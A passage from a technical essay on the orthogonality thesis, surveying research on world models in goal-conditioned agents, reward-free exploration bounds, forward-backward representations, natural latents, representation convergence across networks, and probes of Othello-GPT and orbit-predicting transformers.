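The commenter agreed with most of the substance, however. With equal computing power, one agent will almost certainly end up knowing more about metallurgy and another more about prime numbers, depending on what they want, even if the methods used to build them can produce vastly superhuman AI. Goals therefore affect what an agent knows, but this doesn't count against strong orthogonality, because that thesis compares how well each agent can pursue its own goal. An agent that cares about prime numbers loses little by knowing less about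 metallurgy, unless it needs to build its own computers. It would be at a serious disadvantage if someone gave it the other agent's goal.

MuZero used the same general method to learn three board games and 57 Atari games, training a new network for each, so its designers could change the objective without designing a new method. But a network trained on Breakout would be of little use for chess. These games differ in their worlds as well as their goals, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the goal. Letcher and colleagues kept the world the same, a car on a hill, and trained one agent to reach positions and another to reach speeds. The models they extracted from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than either was to the true dynamics, which suggests that the two goals didn't require very different understandings of the world. But the researchers didn't compare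 how much training each goal took, and a car on a hill has only two variables.

Switching an agent to a new goal never has to take more training than starting from scratch, because a designer can always train a new agent instead. For MuZero at Atari, starting again meant 20 billion frames of play and 12 hours of training for each game. An agent that keeps changing goals may need up to that much training every time, while an agent trained on the new goal from the start needs it once, as it would for any other goal. In the corridor, the new agent's model needs one more bit to record whether the lamp is on, as would the model of any agent rewarded for leaving it on. None of these experiments shows that a new goal requires anything beyond this.

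## Agents trained to pursue any goal they are given

If a designer expects to change an agent's goal often, they can make the goal one of the agent's inputs. The same network can then pursue any goal in some large set, and switching goals only requires a new instruction. The agent's model of the world can't leave out as much as MuZero's did. For small worlds, there are theorems about how much the agent has to learn.

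### What counts as a general agent

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents in a world with a finite number of states and actions. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the world moves to state $s'$ with probability $P_{ss'}(a)$. These probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal-conditioned agent receives a goal and picks an action based on that goal, the current state and what has happened so far.

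The simplest goals require the agent to be in one of a given set of states now, at the next step, or eventually. Longer goals combine several of these sub-goals in sequence or as alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine, by taking a series of actions that each have the right result, or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth $n$ of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

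The failure rate $\delta$ compares the agent with the best possible agent. For every goal of depth up to $n$,

$$P(\text{agent succeeds}) \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\,P(\text{best possible agent succeeds}).$$

If the best possible agent would repair the machine or find the engineer 80 per cent of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.25 does so at least 60 per cent of the time.

Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch what it does can work out how its world behaves. For $n$ greater than 1, the estimate $\hat P$ of each transition probability $P$ satisfies

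$$\left|\hat P - P\right| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For an event with probability 0.5 and an agent that always does as well as possible ($\delta = 0$), the error is at most 0.1 at depth 51 and at most 0.01 at depth 5,001. Greater depth can make up for lower competence, so an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one still reaches the 0.1 bound at depth 501.

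### Reading a probability from a choice

The method offers the agent a choice between two bets. For example, a stiff door opens with probability 0.3 each time a robot pushes it, then swings shut. An experimenter gives the robot this goal: either wave, then push the door 50 times and have it open at most $k$ times, or nod, then push the door 50 times and have it open more than $k$ times. The robot can affect the door only by pushing it, so the only decision that matters is whether to wave or nod.

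If $k$ is 5, the robot should nod, because the door will almost certainly open more than five times. If $k$ is 25, it should wave. The better choice switches from nodding to waving at $k = 15$, because the chance of at most 14 openings is 0.45 and the chance of at most 15 is 0.57. An experimenter who sees the robot start waving at $k = 15$ can infer that the door opens about 15 times in 50.

The experimenter can learn nearly as much from a less competent robot. With a failure rate of 0.5, the robot can choose the worse bet only when that bet is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one, which happens only at $k = 14$ and $k = 15$. It must nod at every lower $k$ and wave at every higher one, so the experimenter's estimate still falls between 0.28 and 0.32. More pushes make the estimate more precise, which is why the bound shrinks with depth.

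The robot doesn't have to be good at everything for this to work. Cifuentes (2026) points out in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that estimating one probability takes about $n$ goals of this form, while the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. Each bet on the door is still a complicated goal, because "at most $k$ openings" is a long list of alternatives, one for each order in which the door could open and stay shut. Cifuentes replaces each of these bets with a choice between two sequences, such as the door opening $r$ times in a row or staying shut $s$ times in a row. For agents that don't randomise, these simpler bets give an error that shrinks like $\log n / n$, faster than the original $1/\sqrt{n}$.

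Richens and colleagues tested their method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on recordings of random behaviour, and longer recordings produced agents that could handle deeper goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of them, but the method's estimates were still accurate on average. The average error shrank in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ was the greatest goal depth at which an agent's success rate was, on average, within 4 per cent of the best possible.

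By contrast, a second theorem in the paper shows that no method can extract a useful estimate of any transition probability from a myopic agent, even an optimal one. Myopic agents look only one step ahead, because their goals must come true immediately after their first action. Their choices show at most which action is likeliest to work. If a myopic robot pushes the door instead of knocking, an observer learns that pushing works at least as often as knocking, but both could work almost always or almost never.

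### From a few goals to many

These results support orthogonality. An agent with a model of the transition probabilities can plan for any goal about the same states without collecting new data, even if the goal is nothing like the bets used to recover the model. An agent that is competent at a small set of long goals therefore already has the information it needs for a huge number of others, since each is at worst a derived variable. The bound also tightens as the agent becomes more capable, so it needs less new information to pursue a new goal.

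An agent that has information about its world may not be able to use it. The theorem concerns the agent's behaviour, unlike studies that search inside a network for a model of an Othello board, and Richens and colleagues say that it doesn't show whether the agent plans with a model. An outsider might have to extract the model and give it to a separate planner. In their test world, extracting the model would require estimating $20 \times 5 \times 20 = 2{,}000$ probabilities. With an optimal agent, the experimenter can find each switching point by repeated halving, which takes about 13 bets at depth 5,001, or 26,000 bets in all. But nobody could test an agent on every pair of states in a world with 30 yes-or-no features.

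Agents can also be ignorant of rare events. If something happens once in 10,000 tries, the error bound for a perfect agent at depth 5,001 is 0.0002, twice the event's probability. The agent could behave as if the event never happened and still satisfy the theorem. Reducing the bound to a tenth of the event's probability would take a depth of about two million. This matters if the new goal is to prevent a rare accident, because the agent's old goals may not have required learning what causes it.

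The most important limit for the dispute about ontologies is that the goals refer to a fixed set of states. If the states record a house's temperature but not its radon level, success at every goal about those states doesn't show that the agent knows anything about radon. A designer could add radon to the states, and an agent that then succeeded at radon goals would have to know how radon behaves. But this assumes the agent can succeed at those goals, which critics deny.

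Cifuentes's extension to agents with incomplete observations makes this clearer. It also covers agents that randomise, as long as the failure rate is below one half. The limit is needed because a robot that tosses a coin to decide whether to wave or nod always does at least half as well as the best possible robot, yet its choice reveals nothing. Under these conditions the method works even if every state looks the same to the agent. A blindfolded robot can move at random until it has pushed the door 50 times, and with no time limit this is as good as any other plan. It never learns whether it won, but it still has to choose the right bet at the start, which requires knowing how often the door opens.

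The result depends on stating the goals in terms of the true states. Cifuentes notes that if the goals are stated only in terms of what the robot observes, a blindfolded robot can be optimal without knowing anything about the world. The theorems also assume a fixed set of states, so they don't cover ontology shifts.

### The data needed for every reward

The theorems assume an agent that is already competent, and becoming competent takes data. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020) works out how much more data an agent needs if it doesn't know its goal in advance. The agent first explores without any reward. Someone then chooses a reward function, possibly a difficult one, and the agent has to find a nearly optimal policy from the data it has already collected.

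Let the world have $S$ states and $A$ actions, let each episode last $H$ steps, and let $\varepsilon$ be how far the policy may fall short of the best total reward. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an agent that knows its one reward from the start needs about $SAH^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. An agent that must be ready for every reward needs at least

$$\frac{S^2 A H^2}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Jin and colleagues also give a method that needs about $S^2AH^5/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, plus a term that matters less as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. This left a gap in the power of $H$. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) closed it for worlds whose transition probabilities can change from step to step within an episode. In those worlds, preparing for every reward requires $S^2AH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, compared with $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ for a single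 reward. In both settings, preparing for every reward multiplies the data needed by the number of states.

A die with 1,000 faces shows where the extra factor comes from. After 1,000 rolls, a gambler can estimate how often an even number comes up to within a couple of percentage points, but about 37 per cent of the faces will not have come up. If an opponent looks at the rolls and then offers a bet that pays on exactly those faces, the gambler would estimate from the rolls that the bet never wins, though it wins more than a third of the time. To be safe against any bet chosen after the rolls, the gambler must know how likely every face is, and the data needed for that grow with the number of faces.

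A gambler who has a long list of bets before rolling needs far fewer rolls to be safe against all of them. By Hoeffding's inequality, the number of rolls that guarantees a given accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the number of bets. For 99 per cent confidence, a million bets take less than four times as many rolls as one bet, and all $2^{1000}$ possible yes-or-no bets take about 130 times as many.

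The same is true of exploration. Ridel and Cohen show that if the reward comes from a list fixed in advance, and the list isn't enormous (its length is at most polynomial in $S$, $A$ and $H$), the leading term of their bound is again $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$, as for a single reward. But the bound's other term, $S^2AH^4/\varepsilon$, is larger unless $\varepsilon$ is below about $1/(SH)$. With 1,000 states and 10 steps, that means a shortfall of less than about 0.0001 out of a possible total reward of 10. For coarser accuracy, nobody has yet proved that a list of goals needs no more exploration than a single goal.

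Strong orthogonality is about agents with one goal each, so the extra data needed to prepare for all goals at once doesn't count against it. Someone who wants an agent to make paperclips can tell it so at the start, and has no reason to collect data for every other goal. The factor of $S$ comes from leaving the goal undecided, and it supports Millidge's claim that switching goals at runtime is inefficient.

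The agent has to collect this data only once, and can then take on any number of rewards. Exploring separately for each reward would use as much data after roughly $S$ rewards. The guarantee assumes that no step gives a reward of more than 1 and that the agent may ignore states it can hardly ever reach. A goal whose value depends almost entirely on one very unlikely outcome therefore needs a much smaller $\varepsilon$ and far more data.

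### Storing the answers in advance

After reward-free exploration, an agent has a model but still has to plan from scratch for each new reward. In *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, Touati and Ollivier (2021) tried to do the planning in advance as well. Their method, forward-backward representations, turns a reward into a short list of numbers, which a trained network converts directly into behaviour.

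The method is based on predicting where a policy leads. Let $M^{\pi}(s,a,s')$ be the expected number of future visits to $s'$ if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows policy $\pi$, with later visits counting for less. The value of the action is the sum over all future states of visits times reward:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} M^{\pi}(s,a,s')\, r(s').$$

A complete table of $M$ would be huge, so the method approximates it with two networks that each output $d$ numbers. The forward network $F$ summarises where the agent is going, and the backward network $B$ summarises each state it might reach. If $\rho(s')$ is the share of the training data in which $s'$ appears, the approximation is

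$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s') \approx F(s,a,z)^{\top} B(s')\,\rho(s').$$

Substituting this into the sum gives

$$Q(s,a) \approx F(s,a,z)^{\top} z, \qquad z = E[\,r(s)B(s)\,],$$

where the average runs over states in the training data. The policy $\pi_z$ simply takes the action with the highest $F(s,a,z)^{\top}z$.

During training, the agent practises with random values of $z$ and adjusts both networks until they correctly predict where each policy goes. The designers don't need to supply rewards, although *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) classes the method as only "pseudo reward-free" because every $z$ stands for some reward. Giving the trained agent a new goal requires computing only one average. In the experiments in *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* (2024), Cetin, Touati and Ollivier computed this average from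 100,000 stored states and then used the policy without further training.

If the approximation of $M$ is exact, $\pi_z$ is optimal for every reward. Touati and Ollivier prove that an exact approximation is possible in a finite world if $d$ is large enough. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that $d$ has to be at least the number of states times the number of actions. With any smaller $d$, the predicted values for some rewards are wrong by an arbitrarily large amount. Cetin and colleagues used a $d$ between 64 and 256 for worlds with infinitely many states, so their agents could represent only a small part of the space of rewards.

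### Two lamps that should match

Touati and Ollivier acknowledge that, as a result, the agent treats any reward that is uncorrelated with $B$ as zero. Such a reward can be ordinary. Suppose a room has two lamps. Let $x$ be $+1$ if the left lamp is on and $-1$ if it is off, and let $y$ be the same for the right lamp. In the training data, the lamps are independent and each is on half the time. The agent's backward features are $B = (x, y)$.

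If the designers want both lamps on as much as possible, they can use the reward $x + y$, which gives $z = (1, 1)$. Suppose instead that they want the lamps to match. The reward is then $xy$, which is $+1$ when both lamps are on or both are off, and $-1$ otherwise. Since $x^2$ and $y^2$ are always 1,

$$z = \big(E[xy \cdot x],\; E[xy \cdot y]\big) = \big(E[y],\; E[x]\big) = (0, 0).$$

Every action then has a value of zero, so the agent is indifferent to whether the lamps match.

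The agent's features already include both lamps, and a single multiplication would show whether they match, so "matching" is a derived variable that needs almost no computation. The encoding loses this goal because it only adds up correlations between the reward and one feature at a time. Better training with the same features wouldn't help. According to *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025), if an agent with fixed features encodes rewards in this linear way and has no reason to expect one reward more than another, its best policies are those that are optimal for weighted sums of its features. No weighted sum of $x$ and $y$ can represent whether the lamps match.

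In practice the result might be worse than indifference, because the agent estimates $z$ from a sample. With 100,000 states, each entry would typically be off by about 0.003. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change which policy is best, so engineers often rescale $z$ to a standard length. Here, that would make the noise as large as the $z$ of an ordinary goal. The agent would then try to keep each lamp permanently on or permanently off, depending on which states happened to be sampled. The lamps would end up matching half the time, but otherwise the agent would work hard to achieve the opposite of what its designers wanted.

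Adding $xy$ as a third feature fixes this. With $B = (x, y, xy)$, the reward $xy$ gives $z = (0, 0, 1)$, and the agent can learn to make the lamps match. Twenty lamps form 190 pairs, so 190 extra features cover every goal of making two lamps match. But a goal can depend on any group of lamps, such as whether an even number of them are off, and the product of their values measures this. Twenty lamps form $2^{20} - 1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ groups. An agent able to pursue every possible reward needs a feature for each group's product, and one more for a constant.

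Each additional lamp doubles that number, so the more of the world an agent learns about, the harder it is to prepare it for every goal. The features also require computation every time the agent compares actions, because it uses all of them whatever its goal. But any particular goal still adds only one feature, so someone who only wants the lamps to match can build an agent with three features.

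The agent could also plan instead of relying on stored answers. With a model of how the lamps work, it can predict outcomes and score each one by multiplying $x$ and $y$. It needs no special feature for the product, but it has to plan again for each new goal.

### How much the limit matters in practice

These agents learn their features instead of being given hand-picked ones, and as $d$ shrinks, the learned features stop capturing some goals before others. Touati and Ollivier expected a small $d$ to preserve the broad layout of a reward and blur its details. In a maze with four rooms, an agent with $d = 25$ often stopped right next to its goal, and its map of values was visibly blurrier than that of an agent with $d = 75$. In the video game *Ms. Pac-Man* and with a simulated robot arm, success at reaching chosen positions rose steadily with $d$, and the best agents did as well as agents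 trained specifically to reach positions. About 100 numbers were enough to navigate *Ms. Pac-Man* from screen images.

The designers made the *Ms. Pac-Man* task easier by training $B$ only on the player's position. With a modest $d$, an agent trained this way can handle any reward that depends on that position, even a complicated one. But it could not represent a reward for luring the monsters into one corner, except to the extent that the player's position correlates with theirs, even though $F$ processes the whole screen. Touati and Ollivier recommend building the relevant variables into $B$ whenever designers know them, which means deciding in advance which family of goals the agent should serve.

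Zheng and colleagues found a problem that arises whether or not the rewards are unusual. The policies depend on $F$, and $F$ has to predict where those policies lead, so updating $F$ changes what it has to predict. In a world with three states and three actions, the errors were still substantial after 100,000 training steps. Their alternative learns to predict only where the behaviour that produced the data leads, then improves on that behaviour once for each reward. Its errors in the three-state world fell below one in ten million, and it scored higher than the original method in eight of ten sets of harder tasks, though several of the differences were small. The alternative trains more reliably, but a single improvement may not be enough to reach the best policy.

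Cetin and colleagues changed the linear encoding itself. Their agent computes $z$ in blocks, and the features in later blocks depend on the numbers in earlier ones. If the first block shows that the reward is in the top left corner, the next can use features that distinguish places within that corner. This raised the score by about 15 per cent for a robot arm that had to reach precise positions. In other tests the gains were modest, and the researchers concluded that a lack of expressive features was probably not the main obstacle in their tests.

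This remedy depends on the first block differing between goals. If the first block for the 20 lamps contains only the lamps themselves, then every goal that is a product of two or more lamps gives a first block of zeros. The later features are then the same for all of those goals, so the agent again has a linear encoding with too few numbers. A first block that mixed the lamps in other ways could separate more goals, but the agent would still have only $d$ numbers to describe a reward that takes a million to specify.

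Some goals are not sums of rewards. For example, someone might want a robot to divide its time evenly between two rooms, and no reward for being in either room quite expresses that. The best policy for such a goal may have to be random, but the standard method can end up producing only policies that always do the same thing in the same state. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) proposes a variant that learns a richer set of policies, including random ones, to cover such goals.

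The most ambitious agent built on these representations is Meta Motivo, which controls a simulated human body. Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) report in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* that when $d$ is finite and the data cover the possibilities poorly, the basic method tends to collapse to a few policies of little use for the tasks people care about. They therefore trained the agent to favour movements that resemble recordings of real people. Meta Motivo can follow a reward, reach a pose or copy a motion without further training, and it is competitive with methods built for each type of task. However, this training no longer treats all rewards equally, so the agent is presumably worse at goals that require movements the body could perform but no person makes.

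An agent trained to pursue any goal can do nearly as well as specialists when the goals are ordinary. Cetin and colleagues compared such an agent with specialists on nine standard sets of recordings of simulated walkers, runners and hoppers. Only the specialists were given the rewards during training. The general agent scored a total of 720, against 753 for the best specialist method and 693 for another strong one. However, the recordings came mostly from agents attempting the task that was later tested, so the data already favoured that goal. Asking the same agents to keep two joints in matching positions, or to hop an even number of times, would better test whether they can pursue any goal they are given.

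## Which variables neural networks learn, and whether they agree

An agent's designers can choose some of its variables, but most large networks learn their own from data. The efficiency objection to strong orthogonality works only if capable networks learn roughly the same variables, so that the same goals are hard for all of them to pursue efficiently.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, expects neural networks to largely agree on which variables they learn. In a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he describes the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that many kinds of mind in our world will come to use roughly the same abstractions, that these are mostly the ones people use, and that they consist of information that stays relevant at a distance. A water bottle contains an astronomical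 number of particles, but six numbers give its position and orientation, and someone across the room needs to know little else. Noise soon wipes out any trace of how individual molecules were moving. An agent that wants to affect distant things can do so only through information that persists over that distance.

Wentworth's evidence includes how children learn words. A baby can learn "apple" from one or two examples, even though the number of ways to sort images into apples and non-apples is enormous. The baby must already have picked out likely things to name. This shows that people share concepts before they share words, but people also share a brain design, so word learning is weaker evidence about other kinds of mind.

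Wentworth told AXRP that the mathematics did not yet address which agents would converge. Good performance alone doesn't guarantee readable concepts, because a system could encrypt its inputs, decrypt its outputs and still act optimally. Wentworth expects the pressure toward readable concepts to come from selection for strategies that keep working when the data or parameters change slightly.

### When one agent's concept must exist in another's

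*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a theorem about when one agent can translate another's concepts. A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that a model uses to explain observed data. Suppose Alice and Bob each model 1,000 rolls of a die with an unknown bias. Call the first 500 rolls $X_1$, the other 500 $X_2$, and the bias $\Lambda$.

The bias meets two conditions. One is mediation: for anyone who knows the bias, the first 500 rolls contain no further information about the other 500. The other is redundancy: either half is enough to work out the bias, at least approximately. In symbols,

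$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda), \qquad \Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2).$$

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable natural if it meets both conditions. Temperature is another example. You can work out the temperature of gas in a closed container from any sizeable chunk of it, and once you know the temperature, measuring one chunk tells you almost nothing more about a distant one.

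Suppose that Alice's latent variable is natural, that Bob makes the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$, and that Bob's latent variables satisfy mediation. Then Alice's variable is a function of Bob's. Both halves contain the bias, so it is part of what the halves have in common, and mediation means that Bob's variables capture everything the halves have in common.

Redundancy is also necessary for this guarantee. Bob could use the complete record of the first 500 rolls as his latent variable, since it trivially satisfies mediation. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's variable must then be computable from that half alone. The same argument applies to the other half.

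The result holds approximately when its conditions hold approximately. In one of the paper's examples, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches nearly always give the same answer unless the coin is close to fair. On average, seeing one batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's answer.

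A natural latent variable is native or derived for every agent that meets the theorem's conditions. This also partly answers the problem of the diamond maximizer. If a new theory makes the same predictions as the old one about two parts of the world, and its variables account for everything that links those parts, any natural latent variable from the old theory can still be computed in the new one. The shape of a piece of wire is probably such a variable, because photographs taken today and tomorrow would both show it and have little else in common. An agent that can compute the shape needs only a definition of which shapes count as paperclips, and that definition has to be supplied just once.

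The theorem does not limit how much computation it takes to get one variable from another. If Bob keeps the first 500 rolls as an encrypted record, the bias is still a function of that record, but Bob has to decrypt the record to find the bias. The theorem also does not cover every variable someone might care about. Whether the 17th roll was a six is a clear question, but only one half of the data contains the answer, and an agent that stores just the bias has discarded it. Some pairs of observations have no natural latent variable. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that efficient systems will tend to use natural latent variables where they exist, because such a variable is the smallest that links the two parts, but they offer this as an intuition, not a theorem.

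### Comparing images with captions

As evidence that real networks agree, Wentworth and Lorell cite *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that networks trained on different data and for different objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

To test the idea, Huh and colleagues took pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. A vision model turns each picture into a list of numbers, and a language model does the same with each caption. The lists have different lengths and their entries have different meanings, so nobody can compare them directly. For each picture, the researchers instead found the ten other pictures with the most similar lists, and for its caption the ten other captions with the most similar lists. They then counted how many picture-caption pairs appeared in both groups. With $n$ pairs, the score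 is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_{\text{picture}}(i) \cap N_{\text{caption}}(i)|}{10}.$$

A score of 1 means that all the neighbours are the same in both models. With the 1,024 pairs in the test, two unrelated models would score about 0.01.

Language models that predicted text better scored higher, but even the best reached only about 0.16, which means they shared one or two neighbours in ten with a vision model. The researchers also compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks were more alike. They suggest three causes: few representations suit many tasks, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and training favours simple solutions.

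Huh and colleagues leave open whether a score of 0.16 indicates strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with a lot left to explain. They expect convergence only among systems that must do many tasks well, since a system with one narrow purpose may do better with shortcuts. Two models also can't both represent information that only one of them receives.

### Cars in the same pose, cars of the same make

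Two critiques from 2026 narrow the claim considerably. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) examines similarity measures that compare the whole arrangement of items, not just the nearest neighbours. Many of these measures give two unrelated networks a score above zero, and the score rises when the networks use longer lists of numbers to represent each item. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs that could match by chance. More capable models tend to have longer lists and more layers, so their scores would rise even if the models weren't becoming more alike.

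To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions many times, measured how high the scores went by chance, and counted only similarity above that level. The correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models then fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one widely used global measure, but stayed near 0.85 when similarity was measured by the overlap of nearest neighbours. They conclude that networks are becoming more alike in which things they place close together, but not in the distances between things.

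Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) then tested the neighbour measure itself in *Back into Plato's Cave*. In a set of 1,024 pictures, a car's nearest neighbours may be the only other cars in the set. With millions of pictures, a vision model can pick out cars in the same pose, while a language model picks captions about the same make. When the set grew from 1,024 pairs to 15 million, the overlap in ten nearest neighbours between vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. This is still far above chance, but pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in similarly large collections.

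When the neighbourhood grew with the collection, so that it always contained the nearest 1 per cent, the agreement between vision and language held steady. The models therefore share broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently. Longer captions increased the agreement, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words. Koepke and colleagues found that, among recent language models, similarity to vision models levelled off as scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge rose. The earlier trend, in which better language models were more similar to vision models, partly continued when they used two measures of text prediction and common sense instead.

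Other work from 2026 agrees that the original evidence was weak. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) ranks neighbour overlap among the least demanding tests of agreement, and *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) finds no consensus on what the networks are supposed to converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that correlations can't establish what a representation is about. For example, two networks could group every emerald seen so far in the same way even if one had learned "green" and the other "grue".

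None of these scores quite measures what matters in the dispute about goals. Suppose two robots record the temperature and humidity of 1,000 houses, and the two quantities are unrelated. One robot multiplies its temperature readings by 100, and the other does the same to its humidity readings. They would agree on only about 1% of each house's nearest neighbours, barely more than chance, yet either could convert its records into the other's with two multiplications. A low score therefore doesn't show that translation is difficult. Two robots without radon meters could also agree about everything they record, so a high score doesn't show that a particular variable is present. To find out whether a network has a variable, researchers have to look for that variable inside it.

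### Black discs and "my" discs

The board game Othello is a much-studied case. Black and White take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network called Othello-GPT to continue lists of moves with legal ones, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board.

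To see whether the network kept track of the board anyway, they used probes, which are small separate classifiers that predict something from a network's internal numbers. Each probe classified one square as black, white or empty. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports that probes with two layers got 1.7 per cent of squares wrong on the trained network, compared with 26.2 per cent on a network with random parameters. Linear probes, which can only add up weighted numbers, did little better than guessing.

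Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that Othello-GPT records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, which was not the variable the earlier linear probes had been trained to detect. When the researchers trained linear probes to distinguish "mine", "yours" and "empty", the error rate fell below 10 per cent. They could also change the network's predicted moves by adding or subtracting the directions identified with these probes, so the network was using this information.

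Let $m$ be $+1$ for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and $-1$ for one of the opponent's. Let $t$ be $+1$ if it is Black's turn and $-1$ if it is White's. If black is $+1$ and white is $-1$, a disc's colour is

$$c = m\,t.$$

Since Black and White move about equally often, $m$ alone gives almost no information about colour, and a linear probe can't multiply, which was also the problem in the example of the two lamps that should match. The choice of variable makes sense for the task because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players when stated in terms of "my" discs and "yours", but needs two versions when stated in terms of black and white.

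Colour is therefore a derived variable for Othello-GPT. To count the black discs, a program reading the network's state would count "mine" on Black's turn and "yours" on White's. This takes only one extra check at every position, regardless of the difficulty of the game or the skill of the player.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained networks on Othello moves, then trained them further to judge whether the board held more black or more white discs. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, reached 95.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 75.4 per cent for the same kind of network without the earlier training. Learning only to make legal moves therefore helped the network learn to judge which colour had more discs.

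The networks do not keep everything, however. With 64 squares, an error rate of 1.7 per cent means about one wrong square per board. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to reproduce the whole board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. Boards that allow the same moves are interchangeable for the original task, much as the lamp made no difference to the agent in the corridor. The network might therefore be less reliable for a goal that depends on one particular square than for one that depends on the overall balance of colours.

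A successful probe doesn't show that a network uses what the probe reads. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023), linear probes could read the state of the Othello board from even a one-layer network, but changing that information didn't have the expected effect on the network's moves. A four-layer network did use the information. If the one-layer network were trained on a new goal, it would already have the variable, but training would still have to connect it to the choice of move.

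### Good orbits, bad forces

Colour was easy to recover from Othello-GPT, but Vafa and colleagues also studied a network from which a simple physical quantity was surprisingly hard to recover. They simulated planets orbiting stars and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. The training data contained 10 million sequences and 20 billion tokens (the units in which such a network reads its data). On solar systems the network hadn't seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position.

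Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network had learned Newton's mechanics or some other way of predicting how orbits continue. In Newton's theory, the positions, velocities and masses of the bodies determine how they move next. The researchers made 100 small datasets, each with 100 examples labelled by a different simple function of these quantities, and trained a separate copy of the network on each. If the network had organised its knowledge around these quantities, the copies should have given similar answers for orbits in similar states. Instead, their answers often differed between such orbits, and they often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states.

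A more direct test used the force of gravity between a planet and its sun,

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance between them. The researchers gave the network the true force at 1 per cent of the points on the orbits of our own solar system and trained it to predict the rest. Its predictions were poor. A very simple method that was given the true positions, velocities and masses did well with the same labels, so the labels contained enough information for a learner that already had the right variables.

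Next they trained the network to predict the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems. They then used a formula-searching program to summarise the network's predictions. On five samples, the program found five different laws, all wrong. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ and another was $F \propto \sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1)$. With the simple method's predictions, the program found Newton's law every time.

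The network had not adopted these formulas as laws. The cosine of a cosine always lies between 0.54 and 1, so the force in the first formula varies by less than a factor of two. In the simulated systems, a planet's typical distance from its star ranges from 0.3 to 42 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. That range alone changes the true force by a factor of almost 20,000. The search program probably returned such odd formulas because the network's predictions followed no simple law.

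A planet's mass is also almost an absent variable in these data, although the strength of the force depends on it. A heavy planet and a light one follow practically the same orbit around a much heavier star, because gravity pulls harder on the heavy planet but it is also harder to move. This can't explain the whole failure, though. In the test on our solar system, the researchers rescaled the forces on each planet so that its mass made no difference. In the larger test, they revealed two true forces from every system, which is enough to work out the effect of the masses. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where each visibly moves the other, and the results were much the same.

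In the solar system test, force was a derived variable. It points at the sun and depends only on distance, and the input already contained both positions. But the network hadn't organised those positions in a way that let it learn the connection from a few examples. A goal such as "keep the force on this planet below a certain level" would need more training data or a different network. Either change would be needed only once, but this case shows that a variable can be hard for a network to learn even when its formula is short and the input contains everything needed to calculate it.

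Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models from 2025, giving them 450 positions and ten force values per solar system without explaining what the values were. Most of the predictions were poor. Newton's law was certainly in the models' training data, so they had the concept but failed to recognise where it applied. Models have improved so much since then that the result is weak evidence about current ones.

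### Would more data or a larger network help?

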